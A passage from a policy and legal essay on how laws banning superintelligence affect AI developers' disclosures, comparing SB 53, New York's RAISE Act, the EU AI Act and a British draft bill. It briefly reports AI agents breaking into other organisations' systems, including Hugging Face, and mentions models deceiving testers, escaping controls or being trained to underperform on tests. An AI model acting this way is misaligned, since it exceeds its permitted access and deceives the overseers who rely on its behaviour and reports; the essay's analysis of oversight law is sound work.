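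Some critics regard predictions of doom as another form of advertising for the AI industry. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, calls many of the warnings "distraction tactics" and thinks large companies use them to lobby for rules that would shut out smaller competitors. Mistral is one of those competitors, so he has an interest in saying this. If he is right, the public would lose less than it seems when executives stop talking about extinction. His explanation works less well for incident reports. Anthropic seems unlikely to win customers by announcing that its models had broken into other organisations' systems, although what the models could do may have impressed some readers.

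Supporters of publicity would say that bad news ought to hurt a company. The Future of Life Institute says it publishes the index to put pressure on companies' reputations, and its panel wants people to keep reminding companies of their commitments. A laboratory embarrassed by its own report has a reason to prevent the next incident. This only works if the laboratory keeps reporting, so silence has to be penalized too. The panel did this by giving failing grades to companies that offered almost nothing to assess, much as Milgrom's sceptical buyer would, but a criminal court could not do the same.

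### Silence about aims, risks and secrets

A company's leader can warn publicly about AI while the company discloses little about its own models. Musk called AI humanity's biggest existential threat in 2014, and in 2026 he told a jury that it "could kill us all". Yet his company xAI publishes hardly anything about the risks of its models. Under a recklessness rule that requires awareness, Musk's warnings would help a prosecutor show that he knew of the general danger, but they give the public no information about Grok.

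DeepSeek is open in a different way, in that anyone can download its models and run safety tests that the company hasn't published. But its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, rarely speaks in public, and the Future of Life Institute cites a Reuters report that Beijing told the company not to talk to the media without approval. An American or British ban would not explain this silence. It would also be hard to enforce against work done in China, so if DeepSeek gained from such a ban, it would be mainly because of its location. The Institute also warns that Chinese companies may publish fewer voluntary commitments because they deal with their regulators in other ways.

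Mistral's silence about superintelligence may be sincere, since Mensch has said that he doesn't believe in AGI and that talk of it is about "creating God". If it is, a ban that treated Mistral more leniently than OpenAI would be working as intended. Z.ai's chief executive, Peng Zhang, is the only one of the nine companies' heads to have signed the call for a prohibition, but the company still got a D for sharing information.

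Safe Superintelligence states its aim plainly but discloses very little else, and neither ranking includes it. If a ban led it to hide that aim, outsiders would lose little as long as they could learn about its research some other way. Because the company has no product, there may be no other way.

Some secrecy protects the public. A laboratory that published its most capable model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, would give the model to criminals and hostile governments as well as researchers. In Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, said companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights" so that outside groups can check their work.

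That exception is probably too narrow. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the US National Security Agency called for immediate improvements to cryptography in early December 2026, after new disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Record reported that some of the discoveries behind the official warnings were unpublished. Publishing a method for breaking encryption that people still use could do great harm, but governments could warn people to upgrade without explaining the method.

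A company's willingness to tell a trusted authority in private can help show whether it is keeping secrets for security or to avoid blame. A company worried about attackers loses little by telling the authority, while one worried about blame would least want the authority to know. This test is less reliable when the authority can prosecute the company for what it learns, because then even a company with good security reasons for secrecy has something to fear from telling it.

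Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have also agreed to share information with one another about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. In February 2026 the Forum announced that its members had done so, but it did not say which companies had shared information or what they had shared. Withholding those details may be sensible security, but outsiders can't tell whether it also spares the companies embarrassment.

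### Whether the quiet developers do comparable work

Whether quiet developers would gain unfairly depends on how close their work is to open developers' work. Vals AI, a company that tests models on tasks in fields such as finance and software, publishes scores that allow a rough comparison. For each of five developers, the table shows the score of the leading model Vals AI lists and the developer's grade for openness.

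| Developer | Information sharing, Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Position in Wan and colleagues' ranking, 2025 | Score from Vals AI, 6 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | B- | Middle | 68.9% |
| Anthropic | B+ | Middle | 67.0% |
| OpenAI | B- | Middle | 63.1% |
| Meta | D+ | Middle | 58.2% |
| xAI | D | Bottom | 55.0% |

The three companies that share the most information also have the three best scores in Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks*, and xAI is about 14 points behind Google. These results don't fit the idea that the leading developer is secretive, but five companies are too few to show a general rule. The most capable developers may publish more because they have more safety staff and more dangerous results to report, and because governments and journalists ask them more questions.

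The gap is also smaller than it looks for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download. The best of these are Chinese. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that they reach a given level of ability about four months after closed models. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but its estimate agrees with one from the research group Epoch AI. If a ban stopped only the leading American laboratories, a developer four months behind could reach their present level by the following spring, provided it could keep up its pace without them. DeepSeek and Alibaba are therefore close enough for the critics' argument to matter, though their advantage would come at least as much from being abroad as from being quiet.

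The rankings may also miss the quietest developers. The Chinese electronics company Xiaomi scored slightly higher than xAI in the tests by Vals AI, but neither index grades Xiaomi. None of these comparisons can include a laboratory that has released nothing, so a small team looking for a better learning algorithm might be doing the most important work without appearing in any of them. Under the British draft, stated aims also matter most for this kind of developer.

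Even the open companies say little about some of their most advanced work. A laboratory can use a new model internally for months before releasing it, perhaps to speed up its own research, and the experts found that outside testers had examined little of this period. Anthropic and OpenAI tell the public more than xAI does about the models they sell. It is much harder to judge whether they are also more open about their unreleased models, which are the closest to what a ban on superintelligence is meant to stop.

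## Legal designs that keep the evidence and protect the statement

A legislature can learn about a company's unreleased models without relying on the company's goodwill, and often without punishing it for the evidence it supplies. Lawmakers in other fields have tried several ways of doing this. An AI law that copied them would have to replace the information outsiders lose when developers go quiet and stop a quiet developer from gaining an advantage over an open one that does the same work. Some designs achieve only one of these aims.

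### Rules about conduct

The simplest way to protect a statement of purpose is to make purpose irrelevant to liability. In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome*, Hernández recommends strict liability for building a system that has any of a list of dangerous abilities, whatever its makers intended. Her illustrative examples are copying itself without human help, acquiring resources on a large scale and deceiving people systematically. European data protection law already works similarly, since a regulator can fine a company for weak security even if nobody has broken in.

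Hernández takes arms control as her model. She writes that nuclear treaties name measurable precursors, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or a missile that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, and do not try to ban whatever might end humanity. The comparison is looser than she suggests. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses the 8-kilogram figure to plan inspections, and a country may lawfully hold more. The missile figure comes from an export-control arrangement that isn't legally binding. Inspectors can also weigh plutonium, but there is no agreed way to measure deception.

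Still, under a rule of this kind, the open laboratory's announcement would add nothing to the case against it. Because p₁ would equal p₀ in the speaking condition, any benefit from speaking would make it worthwhile to speak, and the quiet laboratory would lose its advantage.

The usual objection is that firms will stay just under the legal limit. Hernández herself raises this objection to limits on computing power, and compares the likely result to multinationals that legally avoid perhaps 80% of the tax they were meant to pay. Something similar happened with chip exports. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of powerful AI chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers a version limited to 400, and Washington took about a year to tighten the rule.

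Nvidia did this openly. A company that stays below a published limit doesn't have to hide its goals. The harm comes from what it can still achieve below the limit, so the remedy is a lower limit or a second one. Scher and colleagues propose both. Besides capping training, they would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at half its capacity, 16 of them would need about four years to reach the prohibited 10²⁴ operations, but only about two weeks to reach 10²², where the treaty starts to require approval. A hidden cluster of the permitted size could therefore evade supervision but could hardly complete a forbidden run.

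Working just below a limit on abilities is harder, because nobody can predict exactly what a model will be able to do. But a company could skip the test, or train the model to do badly on it. Under ControlAI's draft of the British bill, inspectors could run their own tests, forbid the company to watch or record them, and stop it from keeping the detailed results, so it could not easily prepare a model for the next inspection. Section 13 would also let ministers set thresholds that count as evidence, but not conclusive evidence, of a dangerous improvement. A company just below the threshold would not automatically be legally safe, though it would also be less sure what the law allowed.

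The American bill likewise relies on official testing. According to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, the new agency would monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities at every stage of their life cycle, which should include the months before release. If officials do the testing, a company gains less by skipping its own tests.

Conduct rules make it safer for a company to volunteer information about its aims, but they don't produce that information themselves. They also need something to measure, and a few researchers looking for a better learning algorithm may do nothing measurable until they succeed. For that case, Scher and colleagues add legal limits on research and rely on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce them.

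### Compulsory disclosure

If every developer has to report the same facts, an open developer reveals nothing that its rivals can keep secret. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has required such reporting since January 2026. It defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A frontier developer that, with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and controls catastrophic risks, and can be fined for not following it. With each new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results.

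SB 53 also covers models that a company has not released. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months unless the company proposes another reasonable schedule. Neither of the transparency rankings could supply this information, but the public cannot see the summaries because the law exempts them from public records requests.

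New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with the same two thresholds. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Like California, New York will keep these reports from the public. The state opened its registration website on 10 November. A week later, the attorney general announced a new team of enforcement lawyers, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*. Illinois has passed a similar law that also requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

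The penalties are small for companies of this size. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that New York's is the same for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in $1 million in under 11 minutes. The speaking condition requires a fine for silence to be comparable to the legal cost of speaking, and these fines would make little difference if that expected cost were $1 billion.

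The European Union can fine such a company much more. Its AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which it presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply. Companies that sign agree to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model, and to report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that refuse still have to meet the Act's duties, and the Act gave the Commission power to fine these providers from August 2026, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. For the $50 billion company, 3% is $1.5 billion.

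A recent test of SB 53 was discouraging. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, California said the incident did not meet the law's threshold for reporting. The law could miss such an event because most of its definitions of a critical safety incident require death, injury or a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt or more than $1 billion in damage. The remaining definition covers a model that deceives its own developer to escape controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk.

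OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the hack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A company in that position may simply want better publicity. It also has a sound commercial reason to support a reporting duty, because once everyone knows about its own accident, the duty mostly exposes its competitors' accidents.

### Empty wording, and questions nobody asks

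Companies can meet a duty to disclose while revealing little. Travis Dyer, Mark Lang and Lorien Stice-Lawrence found in *The Evolution of 10-K Textual Disclosure* (2017) that the typical American company's annual report roughly doubled in length between 1996 and 2013, mostly because of new legal requirements. It also became more repetitive and less specific. AI developers were already publishing some uninformative disclosures before SB 53. According to the National Law Review, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert study on which the law drew, noted that much of the industry's transparency was performative. The report also recommended a policy of "trust but verify".

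SB 53 may even encourage vagueness. A company that promises to stop training when a model reaches a stated score can be fined for breaking that promise, while one that promises to "take appropriate measures" will almost always be able to say it did. The argument from candor applies here too, though the penalty is a $1 million fine rather than a life sentence. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) argues that the law "merely provides disclosure of intentions" and does not require demonstrated capabilities or verified compliance. Illinois's auditors could help if they have the authority to call a framework too vague to audit.

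AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy, and calls for California to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. These are reasonable defences of a law about risk, but they don't help with aims, because SB 53 doesn't require developers to disclose what they are ultimately trying to build. The closest disclosure it requires is the "intended uses" of each released model, and a company could truthfully answer "writing and programming" while using a stronger version to automate its own research.

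SB 53's ban on false statements has the same gap. It covers misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about how a large developer follows its framework, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that falsely denied any interest in superintelligence would not obviously violate it.

A legislature could require each developer to tell the regulator, under penalty for lying, what its largest projects were meant to achieve. But if that aim is a crime, an honest answer would be a confession. In *Marchetti v. United States* (1968), the Supreme Court held that the government could not punish a gambler for failing to register as one, because registering would have helped to convict him of illegal gambling. American companies can't claim this protection against self-incrimination, though their executives can. Even where the question was lawful, a guilty company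 would probably lie. The question would still be useful, because the false answer would itself be an offence, like the mislabelling in the synthetic drug cases.

### Protection for reporting yourself

Section 23 of the British draft requires ministers to create a self-reporting scheme, so that people are not afraid to report "accidental or unintended occurrences, results, or activities". To benefit, a company would have to show that it had taken prescribed measures to avoid committing an offence. For example, a laboratory that had filtered its training data as required could report, with less fear of prosecution, that its new model was unexpectedly excellent at hacking.

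The scheme covers accidents, so it does not protect a laboratory's declared aim of building an automated researcher. Declaring the aim may also weaken the laboratory's protection for real accidents. Suppose the open laboratory and the quiet one both find that their agents have suddenly become much better at designing experiments. The open one has published that goal, so it will struggle to argue that the result was unintended. The quiet one had the same goal but did not publish it, so its claim of an accident will sound more plausible. In that case the scheme would put candid laboratories at a greater disadvantage.

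The draft would come into force three months after it became law, but ministers would have six months to create the scheme. For up to three months, a laboratory could commit the offences but would have no protected way to report an accident.

American aviation has the best-known scheme of this kind. In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington while approaching Dulles airport, and all 92 people aboard died. Another airline's crew had narrowly avoided the same kind of crash six weeks earlier, but their airline had warned only its own pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration set up a reporting programme in 1975, and the next year it had NASA, which cannot punish pilots, start collecting the reports. A pilot who files within 10 days can avoid a fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent, involved no crime or accident, and was the first in five years. NASA has received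 about two million reports and removes the names from them.

Under the scheme, the aviation authority can't use the report against the pilot. It can still establish a violation from radar records or other witnesses, but it then waives the penalty. Pilots have a strong reason to report, since they can't know whether somebody else noticed the mistake. An AI developer whose model misbehaved on its own servers may be fairly sure that nobody else noticed, and so have less reason to report. The British draft would also give less reassurance about who reads the reports, because it doesn't provide for a neutral body like NASA. The minister in charge would be the home secretary, who would also send in the inspectors.

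Deliberate offenders need a different kind of offer. Since 1993, the US Justice Department has promised not to prosecute the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess before an investigation starts, or its cooperating executives. Each member therefore has to worry that another will confess first. Nathan Miller, in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009), studied 20 years of federal cartel cases. The number of cartels discovered rose just after the 1993 policy began and then fell below its earlier level, as one would expect if the offer first exposed existing cartels and then discouraged new ones. Miller's model implies that leniency cut the rate of cartel formation by 59% and raised the detection rate by 62%. These figures depend on the model because undetected cartels can't be counted.

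Section 23(4) borrows from this. It requires the scheme to reduce liability for anyone who materially helps the authorities to identify or prosecute an offence by another person, provided they come forward before coming under investigation themselves. But a cartel needs at least two companies, each with evidence against the other, while a laboratory can pursue superintelligence alone. It could not earn leniency by reporting its own deliberate programme. The clause would be most useful for encouraging the laboratory's partners and managers, such as a cloud provider, an investor or a research director, to inform on the company first. A chief executive who knew they could do so might hesitate to tell any of them the real plan.

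Companies also report themselves when nobody else is likely to inform on them, but mainly when they expect inspectors. The US Environmental Protection Agency waives the punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation through a systematic audit, reports it within 21 days and meets several other conditions, including fixing the problem. If the company meets all the conditions except the systematic audit, the agency reduces the punitive part by 75%. In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that facilities were more likely to report violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them, and if they had immunity for what they disclosed. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), they found that facilities that reported violations later complied better, even though the agency inspected them less often.

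Under the environmental scheme, a factory can repair a leak and keep operating, but a laboratory can correct a forbidden purpose only by giving it up. A legislature could adapt the scheme by promising not to prosecute a developer for a past programme if it declared the programme within, say, six months and stopped it. This amnesty would not help a company that wanted to continue. Among those that stopped, older and more outspoken developers would benefit most, because their past essays would no longer count against them.

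### Whistleblowers and missing records

Employees know what a quiet laboratory is building, so protecting those who report it is the most direct way to learn what the laboratory doesn't disclose. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care, where the law often gives them a share of the money recovered, but only 14% in other industries. Health care differs in other ways too, but the gap suggests that rewards matter.

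California's SB 53 protects fewer whistleblowers than its publicity might suggest. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. The new protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who works on automated research and reads the strategy memos probably isn't one of them, though California's general whistleblower law still applies. SB 53 is fairly strong for those it covers. Once an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company has to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

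Section 24 of the British draft would provide anonymous channels for reporting to the police or a similar authority and make retaliation a crime. It would also give immunity to people who acted in good faith and took reasonable steps to prevent the offence. But the immunity covers only prosecution "under this Part", which is Part 4 of the bill, while the superintelligence and automated-research offences are in Parts 2 and 3. An engineer charged with taking part in the company's offence might be covered, because that form of liability is in Part 4, but an engineer charged directly with developing superintelligence might not be. A lawyer would probably advise engineers not to rely on the immunity, so the clause needs correcting before it could encourage them to report.

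Better protection would help most at large laboratories. If it doubled each employee's chance of reporting their employer in the earlier example, the chance of at least one report would rise from 78% to 95% among 300 employees, but only from about 5% to 10% in a team of ten.

The other half of this design punishes people who hide the records. Section 19 makes it an offence to give false information, or to destroy, alter or conceal information, in order to conceal something relevant to enforcing the law. The offence covers only information that section 12 or 13 requires. Section 12 mainly concerns suppliers of computing power, and section 13 concerns the precautions that developers must take. A laboratory that deleted a memo about its long-term goal would break section 19 only if regulations under section 13 had required it to keep such memos.

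Section 27 could fill much of this gap. It lets ministers order a person to preserve specified information that could be relevant to enforcement, without first suspecting an offence. They could send this order to every large developer on the day the law took effect. Missing chats would then be stronger evidence against a laboratory.

The penalty for destroying evidence is too low, however, compared with the penalty for the main offence. Destroying evidence in breach of section 19 or a preservation order carries up to two years in prison, while the offence it might prove carries up to life. An executive who expected a memo to convict them would rather destroy it and risk the two years. American federal law allows up to 20 years for destroying records to obstruct an investigation. And no preservation order can make people write things down, so a careful team could comply by discussing its purpose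 only in person. A legislature could require developers to record why they started each large training run and who approved it, and a false entry would then be an offence in itself.

### Limits on how prosecutors use a statement

A law can also let companies speak freely but restrict how a court uses what they say. Sections 12(12) and 37 of the British draft restrict the use of information obtained through monitoring and enforcement for other purposes, such as a tax inquiry. But they expressly allow the authorities to use it to investigate and prosecute offences under the same law, which is the use a developer would fear most.

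SB 53 has no such limit either. It keeps incident reports from the public but allows the state to send them to the federal government. If Congress passed the American superintelligence bill, a report that a laboratory had filed with California could become evidence in a federal prosecution. Companies would then have a reason to disclose as little as possible in reports meant to help the state learn from accidents.

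A law could prevent prosecutors from using a developer's safety reports to prove purpose or recklessness. US federal law has given hospitals similar protection since 2005. It generally keeps the analyses of medical errors that they send to approved safety organisations from being used in court, but patients' records and other original documents remain available. An AI law could likewise protect a laboratory's report that its model had tried to escape, while letting prosecutors use the logs of the attempt.

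Legislators would have to decide whether investigators could follow leads from a protected report. A complete bar on leads can destroy a strong case. Oliver North, a White House aide, testified to Congress in 1987 about secret arms sales to Iran after being promised that prosecutors would not use his testimony or anything derived from it. A jury later convicted him, but an appeals court set the convictions aside because the televised testimony might have influenced the witnesses. A prosecutor in an AI case might face the same argument whenever an expert witness had read a laboratory's safety report. Protecting only the report itself would avoid this problem but reassure companies less.

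The other remedy is to require corroboration. The US Constitution allows a conviction for treason only on the testimony of two witnesses to the same overt act, or a confession in open court, so a statement made out of court is not enough on its own. Scottish courts require corroboration for criminal convictions, while an English jury can convict on a confession alone. Because the British draft covers the whole United Kingdom, a laboratory's announcement might go further toward a conviction in London than in Edinburgh. Parliament could remove the difference by requiring evidence of conduct that fits the stated aim, such as experiments, purchases of chips or instructions to staff.

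Defenders of a ban can reasonably object to broader protection for developers' statements. If the law ignored everything a developer said about its purpose, a company could announce that it was building superintelligence, use the announcement to raise billions and hire the best researchers, and then stop the jury from hearing about it. Few people would accept that rule for a company that advertised for help with a bank robbery. Under blanket protection, a company could also copy its most incriminating internal memos into a safety report and claim protection for all of them.

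The reply is much weaker against a shield that covers only reports to the regulator about risks and accidents. The speaking condition suggests treating these reports differently from public announcements. A public announcement helps the company recruit and raise capital, so the law has less need to encourage it. A report that a model has learned to deceive its testers mostly benefits other people, and the company has little reason to write one if it can be used in court. Protecting only the reports would preserve the more valuable information, though the open laboratory would still be at a disadvantage for having stated its aim.

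A corroboration rule might even leave prosecutors with more evidence. In the example with 100 firms pursuing superintelligence, 10 still stated their aims after the ban, and their statements led to two extra convictions, for a total of 12. Suppose corroboration halves the number of extra convictions per statement but leads 40 firms to state their aims. Prosecutors then get four extra convictions, for a total of 14. If fewer than 20 firms speak, the rule reduces convictions, and nobody knows how many would speak.

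### The two laboratories under each design

The table shows how each design applies to the two laboratories doing the same work. Only the open laboratory had announced its goal of automating AI research.

| Design | Open laboratory | Quiet laboratory | Problem it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct-based trigger | Its announcement no longer affects liability | Liable on the same terms, if the work is measurable | Quiet advantage; makes candor cheaper |
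| Compulsory disclosure | Reports much that it already publishes | Must report its risks and incidents, or lie | Both for risk; neither for aims |
| Self-reporting scheme | Protected for accidents, but its stated goal weakens the claim | Protected for accidents, with a more plausible claim | Loss of information about accidents |
| Whistleblower and record-keeping rules | Little change | More likely to be exposed | Both, mainly at large firms |
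| Corroboration and protected reports | Prosecutors need its conduct as well as its words | No direct change | Both, in part |

The state laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, would not cover either laboratory, because their training runs use 3 × 10²⁵ operations, less than a third of the size at which those laws begin to apply. The EU's presumption starts at 10²⁵ operations and would cover both laboratories if they sold the model in Europe. A disclosure rule meant to support a ban would need a threshold at least as low as the ban's.

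Combining designs can do more than any one of them. In the earlier example with a $5 billion fine, stating the aim cost the laboratory $1 billion in expectation. Suppose whistleblowers and preserved records raise a quiet laboratory's chance of conviction from 10% to 25%. Suppose also that a corroboration rule halves the share of otherwise failed cases in which a statement would secure a conviction, from two-ninths to one-ninth. An open laboratory's chance of conviction is then about 33%, and stating its aim costs it about $417 million in expectation. A $500 million benefit from the announcement would now exceed that cost, but would not have before. The quiet laboratory's expected fine rises from $0.5 billion to $1.25 billion, so the law also deters it more.

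These gains come mainly from better evidence against the quiet laboratory, which is hardest to get at the start of a project. If each team had ten people and used very little computing power, there would be no large run to inspect and probably no whistleblower. A strict corroboration rule might then prevent the prosecution even of a company that had openly declared its purpose. A possible compromise comes from American conspiracy law, which sometimes requires an overt act but accepts a small, otherwise lawful step toward the crime. Renting the computers for the first experiment might count.
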